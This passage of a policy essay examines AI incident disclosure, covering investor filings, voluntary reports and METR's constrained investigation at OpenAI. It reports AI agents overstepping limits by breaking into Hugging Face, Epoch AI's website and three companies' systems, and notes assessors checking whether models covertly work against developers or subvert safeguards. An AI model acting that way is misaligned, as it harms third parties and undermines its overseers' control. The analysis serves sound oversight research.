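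Labeling incident reports consistently makes trends easier to study, but it cannot add evidence missing from the reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports in five ways, and a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers. Even the labels for each party's role can be debatable. For example, Allmendinger and colleagues found an entry that listed hackers as "deployers" of a Meta system they had exploited.

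Incidents that never reach the press are the greater problem. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that also relies mostly on public reporting, warns that there may be much more severe cases that companies did not report or did not catch. Sean McGregor started work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 expecting companies and governments to contribute their own records, but this has not happened as he hoped, he writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). The Future Society, a nonprofit, has called for a national database that companies would report to, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

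### What companies tell investors

Listed American companies must describe their material risks in public filings. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested whether such filings also mention AI incidents that have already happened. Of 1,389 AI Incident Database entries dated 2019 to 2026, they could match 307 to 21 listed companies. For each of these incidents, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the next 12 months for the most specific mention.

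Companies identified only four of the 307 incidents in their filings. In three more cases, the company reported a resulting lawsuit or investigation without properly describing the incident. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general warnings about a similar technology or kind of harm, and just 84 of those warnings matched both. The filings contained nothing related to the other 22.

The seven disclosed cases mostly involved large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that bought and sold houses with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its driverless-car company. None of the sample's 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content, or its 57 errors by generative AI, led to a specific disclosure.

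The low total seems reliable for this sample. Chincholikar and Chawla reread every relevant filing for 40 incidents in which they had found nothing specific, and found no disclosure they had missed. When the five companies with the most incidents are excluded, 92.5% of incidents still had no specific or legal disclosure, compared with 97.7% overall. The split between four specific and three legal disclosures is less reliable. A second coder classified all three legal cases differently, so the total is between five and seven, depending on who was right. Seven cases are also too few to show whether companies disclose severe incidents more often than minor ones.

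Almost every incident in the study was already in the news, so it shows whether companies told investors about known events, not how many unknown ones they concealed. The companies' silence may also have been lawful, since many incidents make no difference to a company the size of Alphabet. Alphabet and Meta together account for more than half the sample. Chincholikar and Chawla did not search press releases, company blogs or earnings calls. They also excluded 243 incidents because the companies were private, so the results provide little evidence about a developer such as OpenAI.

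Allmendinger and colleagues set companies an easier test, asking whether a company had ever warned investors about the type of risk involved, even if it never mentioned the incident. In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the event nor in its next filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large. Alphabet's filings covered the kind of harm involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the kind involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%.

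Language models did most of the classification, though a human coder closely agreed with them on samples. The result also depends on how narrowly one defines a type of risk. If any warning about AI harm counted as a match, the share without one would fall from 50% to 26%.

Both results are to be expected from rules written for investors. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) want the securities regulator to define the AI incidents that companies must disclose, including major outages and errors that require widespread customer remediation. This would probably produce more disclosures, but a harm that fell entirely on people other than investors could still go undisclosed. Publishing by default would require a duty to the public as well as to shareholders.

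### Two reports on one incident

Some organisations publish incident reports even when they have no duty to. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI models, ran an experiment in which agents tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. On 13 November, Trajectory published a report describing its own mistakes, and Epoch published its account as the target. No regulator required either report (Neely, 2026, *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*).

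The agents first probed the site on 20 October. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Epoch noticed the activity that day, and that Trajectory found it by rereading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. Epoch agreed to take part in further tests from 26 October. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory suspended all of them on 2 November. The public had two detailed accounts 24 days after the first contact, compared with almost ten months for the evidence at Austin.

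The pair is valuable because the two organisations held different parts of the record. Trajectory had the transcripts, while Epoch could see what reached its website. Readers still have to trust the organisation concerned where only one had the evidence. For example, Epoch relied on Trajectory's statement that the model involved was Google's Gemini and did not verify this independently.

Trajectory admitted that it had not obtained Epoch's permission in advance and had lacked additional safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. Neely adds that Trajectory disclosed a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed three minimum standards for companies that test AI: informed consent before the test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

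Neely thinks each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, although he accepts that two reports are little evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. They had also been cooperating for weeks, which a developer and an angry victim might not do.

Other voluntary disclosures have been slower and less complete. Google's models broke into three companies' systems in May 2026 during a test by Irregular, an Israeli evaluation company. Irregular notified the developers in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, and the public learned of the break-ins in September. When Irregular later published its findings, it wrote of "several" and "a handful" of such cases but gave no total, The Record reported.

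OpenAI has notified dozens of affected organisations and published anonymised summaries. In *What Also Happened*, the blogger thezvi complains that OpenAI has been slow and has let the affected organisations decide whether to make their cases public. A victim may have good reasons for wanting privacy, such as an unpatched security hole. But if the victim and the developer both prefer silence, others who run similar systems may never hear of the problem.

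### Lawyers and misreading

Critics object that openness favors companies with the best lawyers. A large company can have its lawyers write a report that complies with the rules and admits almost nothing, while a small one that writes frankly gives its opponents the evidence they need. McGregor wants more incident data but takes this danger seriously. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar lawsuits pending. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing liability. He thinks governments should begin with security incidents, because there are established ways to share information about software vulnerabilities.

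His advice would probably make products safer, but outsiders would learn little from it. Secrecy also favours victims who can afford to sue, since they may obtain the logs through court disclosure while others get nothing. A public docket gives all victims the same facts for free.

Rules like the NTSB's would keep a public investigator's conclusions out of damages suits, but courts could still order an AI developer to disclose its internal emails and analysis. Legislators could protect the analysis separately, as Congress did for hospitals, and require the developer to publish the logs. Companies would then have less reason to avoid writing down what went wrong, although they could still lose a case on the logs alone.

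Misreading is harder to prevent. A docket opens before the board gives its explanation, and journalists may pick the most striking line from thousands of pages. At Austin, early coverage focused on the controller's admission. The board later agreed that his assumption was the main cause, but its recommendations also covered equipment and procedures, which a headline about the admission leaves out.

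Totals are especially easy to misuse. UK AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions and explained that they occurred in 10 of 122 test runs and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Without that explanation, readers might assume there were 19 separate failures. Someone comparing companies would need this kind of context for all of them. Otherwise, a developer that monitors its agents closely, and so finds and publishes more incidents, could look more dangerous than a competitor that hardly checks.

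## The case for supervised access

The UK AI Security Institute could explain its figure of 19 unsanctioned actions because its staff had the transcripts. Supporters of supervised access want a few competent people who do not work for the custodian to read the full record as well, including material that the public never sees, and publish their own conclusions.

Supervised access could give supporters of the other three positions much of what they want. A vetted reader can compare a company's account with the logs without teaching anyone how to repeat an attack, and an engineer can explain a mistake without having it reported in a newspaper. Other fields already allow similar access. The judges in the B-25 case sent the mechanics' reports to a trial judge to read in private, and ASIAS lets university teams work on airline data inside a controlled computing environment.

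Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Those tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the AI company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm, and testing the model alone cannot reveal these. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as an employee. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing seems right.

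The drawback is that everyone else has to trust the readers. If a company chooses them, sets their questions and edits their report, the public may learn little more than the company wanted to tell it. OpenAI agreed terms with outsiders in July 2026 and again in November, and enough detail is public to judge how serious this problem is.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

On 29 July, about two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to let three researchers investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, which evaluates the dangers of advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

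OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions and their behaviour. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The inquiry excluded everything else, including how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and the quality of its own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI explained its choice of dates, but the investigators had no mandate to check whether the start date was right.

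The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days. They began with about 80 transcripts and ended with about 1,300, most of them extremely long, plus 1.2 million entries from the main channel the agents had used to exchange messages. The transcripts contained the models' raw written reasoning. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted them, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

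The investigators got part of this access only because they kept asking. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of records to confirm that they had seen all the relevant activity. They offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting the rest would take too long. OpenAI then repeated one of the investigators' checks and found that their transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It supplied a nearly complete set for the third visit, and the investigators substantially expanded and revised their report.

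The outside researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They also could not run the unreleased model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. The credits paid for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read more transcripts than three people could have read in six days. The investigators therefore relied on a product of the company they were investigating to read much of the record, and more than 100 of the transcripts came from that model.

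### How OpenAI edited the report

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Between 1 and 21 August, the investigators submitted six versions of the report, and OpenAI responded with four rounds of comments or redactions. The comments led to corrections and changes in structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI published its own account on 26 August, the same day as the report. The investigators had not seen that account in advance and did not vouch for it.

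The private version of the investigators' report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed them to publish only thirty, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. The risk that competitors will train on the reasoning is a good reason not to publish a thousand transcripts, but it is harder to see how another seventy short passages would have helped those competitors. Even one passage might still reveal something about OpenAI's training methods, and an outsider cannot judge that without reading it.

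The investigators partly dealt with this by stating on the first page that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader can thus learn whether the hidden material mattered without learning what it was. But the assurance covers only conclusions about the seven agreed questions. It would not help a researcher who wanted to know, for example, how OpenAI's monitoring had performed.

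METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They write that this pressure affected judgement calls they made during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Redaction marks can't show this effect, and outsiders can't measure it because the investigators don't identify the judgement calls and the earlier drafts are private.

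METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed internal models at four large developers, had already described the same pressure. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Omitting weak claims is ordinary caution, but the lack of comparisons is a greater loss to outside researchers, who often want to know whether one developer's failures are typical. METR concluded that future assessments need clearer standards for what the assessor and the public should see.

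Critics think the August investigation was too constrained to count as independent. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the short visits and heavy reliance on AI analysis, and calls the result "not exactly a complete study". The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the investigators had already acknowledged the weaknesses of the AI analysis. Greenblatt wrote that its output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

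The investigators nevertheless called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI had brought them in while its own inquiry was still running, its staff had made time for them in a busy period, and it had shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. This is a fair defence of what OpenAI did, and the public had an outside account within about six weeks of the attack. The exercise is weaker as a precedent because nothing required OpenAI to be so generous. Another developer could cite the same case, offer two days and 80 selected transcripts, and never extend that access.

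### What METR wants for a full investigation

On 28 July, the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI, METR published its view of how such investigations should work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers either leading the work or reviewing it closely. Investigators would try to establish what drove the behaviour, which parts of training produced it and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months, though a narrower inquiry, such as the one at OpenAI, could give the public the basic facts sooner.

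| What METR wants | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and recreate similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for the week of the attack |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None, since training was out of scope |
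| For the deepest inquiries, retraining without part of the data to see what changes | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The missing information about training matters most for preventing future incidents. An investigator can learn from transcripts what an agent did and what reasons it wrote down, but finding out why the model was inclined to behave that way requires examining what the developer rewarded during training. Developers guard this information closely, and experiments that retrain a large model are so expensive that the company would probably have to run them itself under an outsider's direction.

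In October METR set a similar standard for outsiders who evaluate unreleased models. According to Mother Jones, METR said they should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including training code.

### Four agreements in November

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already promised something close to this. On 12 September he said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, which he described as "employee-like access", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

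On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it called embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying they would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". OpenAI's examples included source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. Each assessor gets a different selection. The terms below come mainly from the parts of OpenAI's announcement that thezvi reproduces.

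| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful attempts | METR sets priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is still under negotiation |
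| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, perhaps eight more in early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |

These assessments cover models and safeguards, so none gives a researcher the file on a particular incident, though two come fairly close. Apollo will check whether models tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. METR will see the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring for the chosen run, so it could find incidents that OpenAI missed. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.

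Goodfire's independence is the hardest to judge. It will help OpenAI debug the same models it assesses, and thezvi compares this to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

### Redaction and attestation

Apollo's terms are the most fully public. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch article, reports that Apollo will see relevant code, datasets and training results, and can query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unflattering.

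The same limit applies to publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can check them. On paper, these terms are better than the July agreement with METR and Redwood, which let OpenAI redact anything non-public and left the two sides to negotiate how to describe what had been removed. But an embarrassing finding about an unreleased model will nearly always contain confidential details, so OpenAI will almost always have a permissible reason to request redactions. Apollo's right to explain their effect is therefore probably more useful to readers than the limit on OpenAI's reasons for requesting them.

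Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell the assessors unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI attests to it (formally confirms it). Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitoring logs. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could not publish the engineer's claim, but it could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

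This has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken and may speak more freely if their remarks will not appear in print. But some facts exist only in people's memories. An engineer may recall that a manager dismissed a warning in a meeting but have no document to prove it. The company then decides whether the public hears about its own conduct. At Austin, by contrast, the NTSB put the full interview transcripts in its docket.

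OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint would therefore have to reveal it to the company first, which defeats much of the purpose of approaching an outsider.

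Recent events may make employees more cautious still. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing company secrets. According to KJZZ, OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and denies punishing them for being outspoken. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The three also warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues, which could be true whichever account is correct.

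### The dispute over Altman's pledge

All three former employees regard the November terms as a retreat from the pledge, according to thezvi. Balesni recalled that during his last week he watched outside assessors negotiate over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. He had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR. It did not, but METR got less than it had asked for.

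Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told the radio station that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She thinks only two of the four organisations can really talk to staff. thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step but objects that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

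OpenAI responds that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with the assessors, wrote that they are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Both sides are partly describing different things. The access may well be deep within each project, and METR may not need every Slack channel to answer a narrow question about one training run. But employees are not normally limited to a list of approved colleagues, and OpenAI promises only "some" of the resources its researchers have. The programme does not meet the pledge on its published terms, though the later phases still could.

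Apollo Research secured what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and its reports will list the questions it could not assess. If several developers granted the same rights, researchers could at least compare what each one had withheld.

### Access by consent and access by law

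OpenAI has shown these outsiders only what it agreed to show them. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, has proposed a federal investigator with the power to compel developers to hand over evidence. GovAI wants the law to require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents.

Such powers could resemble those in transport law. The NTSB's investigators may enter an accident site, inspect related records and test the aircraft. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses, and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. With equivalent powers, an AI investigator could have chosen its own dates in the Hugging Face case, interviewed any engineer and demanded that OpenAI restore the main model for testing. It would also have had less reason to soften its report, since it would not need an invitation to the next investigation.

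The legal power to compel cooperation could make some of the work harder. Nine OpenAI researchers helped METR at short notice, and several might have said much less with a lawyer beside them. Investigators would also still need help from people who understand how the logs were produced, who are usually the company's own engineers. The NTSB relies on the manufacturer's specialists too, but they need the board's permission to release information, whereas at OpenAI the investigators needed the company's permission.

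The EU already has a version of supervised access for the most powerful models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, and it can appoint independent experts to do this. It may request access to the model, including the source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. Researchers like those at METR could then work for a public authority rather than at a company's invitation. But the Act's confidentiality rules would bind them too, so the public might see only an outline of their findings.

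American authorities can also seek incident records in court. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. State officials had earlier concluded that the breach did not have to be reported under SB 53. The state could now obtain far more through court disclosure than the short statement its reporting form requires, although a judge may keep much of it confidential.

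A law that created an AI investigator would therefore need separate rules for publication and access. It could require the investigator to make its docket public once the factual work was finished, and let the developer argue for specific redactions before an official who did not work for the developer. Without such a publication rule, the investigator would become another custodian of a full record that outside researchers could not read.

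## Does the prospect of release stop people reporting?

The usual objection to a publication rule is that people will stop reporting if they expect outsiders to read their reports. They may fear being named, being sued or punished, or losing secrets to rivals. Each fear needs its own remedy, because removing an engineer's name does not prevent a lawsuit against the company, and immunity from lawsuits does not protect a trade secret. Most of the reforms that researchers can study changed several of these risks at once, so the evidence that any one fear stops people reporting is weaker than the objection implies.

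### Denmark's 2001 law

In 2000 the head of the Danish air traffic controllers' association said on national television that her members left dangerous events unreported because they feared punishment and disclosure. Parliament responded with a law that came into force in August 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* describes the resulting system as compulsory, strictly non-punitive and strictly confidential. A controller who reports within 72 hours is protected from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage or substance abuse. Anyone who breaches confidentiality commits an offence.

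Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, published the report counts. Controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and they filed more than 900 in the first year under the new law. Reported losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, rose only from about 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the extra reports were about less serious events. A paper for an ICAO conference also claimed "a clear improvement in reporting" after two years.

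These figures have no comparison group. The law introduced the duty to report, the immunity and the confidentiality together, the authorities reorganised reports into four categories, and Naviair's managers campaigned for the new system with letters and briefings. Any of these changes could have raised the count. Nobody knows how many events went unreported before or after, so we don't know what share controllers reported. The jump is so large that the protections probably contributed to it, but we cannot separate the effect of confidentiality from the effect of immunity using these counts.

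The Danish reform also cannot show whether publishing de-identified reports would have discouraged anyone, because the authorities may not disclose the reports at all.

### Fear of exposure

NASA's reporting system is a better test of whether publication deters reporting, because NASA tells pilots that it may publish their accounts without their names. It now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, compared with an average of about 43,000 since 1976. Reporting has grown even as the database has become easier to search, so pilots evidently tolerate this kind of publication.

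Filing a report can also spare pilots a penalty from the FAA. Many reports reach NASA through airlines' own programmes, which offer further protection. The number of reports therefore shows that publication is compatible with a great deal of reporting when names are removed and honest mistakes go unpunished, but it does not show how many pilots would report without that leniency.

Minnesota went further by naming the institution. Since 2003 its hospitals have had to report certain serious events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, and the state publishes the number at each hospital but does not name patients or staff. The first annual report covered 99 events, and hospitals now report several hundred a year, so reporting did not collapse. The rise does not prove that candour improved, because the state has since widened its definitions and some hospitals may still conceal events.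 This is a closer parallel to AI than the Danish system is, because a law could similarly name a developer without naming its engineers.

Hospital executives had expected worse. Weissman and colleagues surveyed 203 chief executives and chief operating officers in six American states (*Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems*, 2005). In the survey, 69% thought that a mandatory system without confidentiality would discourage staff from reporting to the hospital's internal system, and 79% thought it would encourage lawsuits. These were predictions by people whose hospitals stood to be exposed. They might still be right about internal reports, because Minnesota's published totals do not include them.

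Legal protection does not remove all reluctance either. In an online survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, where the law protects people who report, 84% trusted their airline to treat honest mistakes fairly, but 33% admitted to not reporting or under-reporting something. In an earlier Australian survey, 57% trusted their airline to do this and 53% admitted to not reporting or under-reporting. The difference is consistent with protection helping, but pilots in the two places also differ in their employers and training.

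### Fear of punishment and lawsuits

The evidence that prosecution deters reporting is stronger. In December 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport abandoned a take-off in poor visibility because a jumbo jet was being towed across the runway. Nobody was hurt, but prosecutors charged three controllers. Bert Ruitenberg, an official of the international controllers' federation, later wrote that incident reports from Dutch controllers fell by half.

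Sidney Dekker and a colleague claim in PSQH, a patient safety magazine, that the pattern is general. Citing Dekker's own earlier work, they say reporting dropped dramatically or stopped completely when court proceedings threatened to expose people who had used confidential systems. FlightGlobal has also argued that European controllers who fear prosecution do not dare to file reports, so hazards go undetected. The Dutch figure comes from one organisation and from an advocate for controllers, but a change of forms or a publicity campaign would not easily explain a sudden fall after a prosecution. However, the threat was a criminal trial, and a rule that only published de-identified accounts would not create one.

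Research in hospitals gives less support to the idea that fear is the main obstacle. Evans and colleagues (2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia about why staff did not report incidents. The most common complaint, from 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses, was a lack of feedback, though some people may find it easier to complain about feedback than to admit they are afraid. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. Staff had not reported most of the remaining events because they did not think they needed to. A promise of immunity would not lead staff to report incidents they did not recognise.

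Most American states have also passed apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence. Lawmakers hoped that doctors would speak more openly and patients would sue less. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) used claims data from a national malpractice insurer to test whether patients sued less. The laws had no substantial effect on the risk of a claim against surgeons, and they increased the risk of a lawsuit against doctors who did not regularly operate. One possible reason is that an apology alerts patients to an error they would not otherwise have noticed, and they can then look for other evidence of it.

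The University of Michigan's hospitals had better results from a fuller programme, in which staff told patients about errors, investigated them and offered compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study compared a single health system before and after the change, while malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. It suggests at least that admitting errors need not bring more lawsuits if the institution also compensates patients.

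None of this measures how legal privilege affects the number of errors staff report. The closest figure is the share of American general hospitals working with a patient safety organisation, which the health department's inspector general put at 59% in 2019. Congress had created the privilege for patient safety work more than a decade earlier, so many hospitals had still not taken up the protection.

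### How lawyers thin the record

Fear of a lawsuit can change what a company writes down about an incident, even when it investigates properly. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people who deal with computer breaches, including lawyers, insurers, forensic investigators and regulators.

American companies often have a lawyer hire the forensic firm after a breach. If the firm's work helps the lawyer give legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit, the company can argue that it doesn't have to show that work to its opponents in court. The argument is weaker if the company would have commissioned the same report anyway for business reasons, or if many people read it. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a forensic report on its data breach. The bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators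 and its accountants.

The interviewees described how lawyers try to avoid this result. Some tell the forensic firm not to recommend improvements, because recommendations look like ordinary business advice. Some restrict contact between the firm and the client's technicians, or limit who inside the company may read the findings. Many avoid a written report. The security staff responsible for preventing further breaches may therefore never receive a full account of what happened.

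Both sides of the argument about release can use this study. Supporters of confidentiality can argue that investigators recorded less because a court might disclose what they wrote, and that stronger protection would let them write freely. Opponents can answer that the lawyers were already using a form of confidentiality, legal privilege, and that trying to preserve it stopped the findings from circulating. A company that wants to keep its privilege has a reason to hide the analysis even from its own engineers.

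The study proposes protecting incident investigations whether or not a lawyer directed them, while requiring companies to disclose specified forensic evidence. Interviews are a good way to discover what lawyers do after a breach, but they do not establish how common each practice is or how many later breaches a fuller report would have prevented.

### Fear of rivals

Trade secrets matter most when a report contains raw data. A competitor would learn little from the date and short description that California requires, but could learn a lot from a thousand transcripts of a model's reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited how much reasoning METR could quote. It still let METR publish, so this concern reduced what readers saw but did not prevent a report.

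The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the industry body, argues that people wrongly treat information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as the same thing. A warning to other developers has to include the technical detail they need to protect themselves, which a company may want to keep from them. But a report to a regulator can describe a failure without revealing anything to competitors.

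The Forum's own sharing agreement reflects this caution. According to the Future of Life Institute, it is limited to managing risks to national security and public safety. A near miss caused by a badly configured test might not qualify, even though other developers could easily make the same mistake.

Congress has already tried to address most of these fears together, in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law protects companies from liability when they share technical signs of an attack under its rules, exempts what they send the government from freedom of information requests, preserves trade secrets, and relaxes antitrust rules for sharing between companies. Serbu (2015) reported that even before the law passed, the Department of Homeland Security admitted that settling the legal questions would not automatically lead companies to share information.

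The department's inspector general later found that the number of these technical signs shared through its automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, in large part because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, says that weakened liability protections have since strained companies' trust in the government, but it gives no evidence for this. The 93% fall came while the protections were fully in force, so liability protection may be necessary for this kind of sharing but was clearly not sufficient.

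### When the reporter is a company

A controller who makes a mistake can decide alone whether to report it. At an AI company, an engineer may notice the problem, a manager may decide whether it counts as an incident, and a lawyer may decide what to share outside the company. Each fears different consequences, so a promise that reassures one of them may not change what the others do.

The engineer's position is most like the controller's. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks a way to report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, and it forbids retaliation. These protections could help information reach executives, but they do not affect what the company then tells the state.

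For the company, the main risk is legal, and it is hard to estimate. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or new federal laws against developers whose agents break into other systems. The Act was written for people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, so it is awkward to apply to a company whose agent did so without instruction. The FTC had brought 47 cases over unfair or deceptive cybersecurity practices by June 2024, according to *"Reasonable" cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* (Messieh, 2024). Those cases span roughly two decades, so the FTC does bring them, but infrequently.

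Private lawsuits add to the uncertainty. According to *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026), the victim of a rogue agent could sue the agent's developer, the company that deployed it or the company that was breached, and one incident could lead to several claims. A frank report by any of these companies could be used as evidence against that company or the others.

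In 2026 the developers did disclose incidents, but CNA notes that they often did so weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered the incident. Fear of lawsuits may explain part of the delay, but so may embarrassment, poor monitoring or the time needed to investigate. METR worries that it could lose future invitations if it reports candidly, which suggests that a company's reluctance can also affect the outsiders it lets in.

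The argument that release discourages candour is also weaker for AI companies than for controllers, because a transcript usually exists whether or not anyone reports the incident. The prospect of release is therefore more likely to make the company's explanation shorter, later and more heavily edited by lawyers than to erase all trace of an AI incident.

### Safe harbours

The safe harbours that GovAI wants to pilot could protect companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting framework, as IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes. The paper also suggests that developers could pay a sum in advance and get it back in stages if they participated in good faith, so a company that joined and then stayed silent would lose money.

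A safe harbour can protect only the report, so that a regulator may not use the company's own account against it but may still penalise the company on the basis of logs or a victim's complaint. It can instead protect the reported conduct, so that the company isn't penalised at all. The FAA gives pilots who report to NASA a limited version of this second kind of protection.

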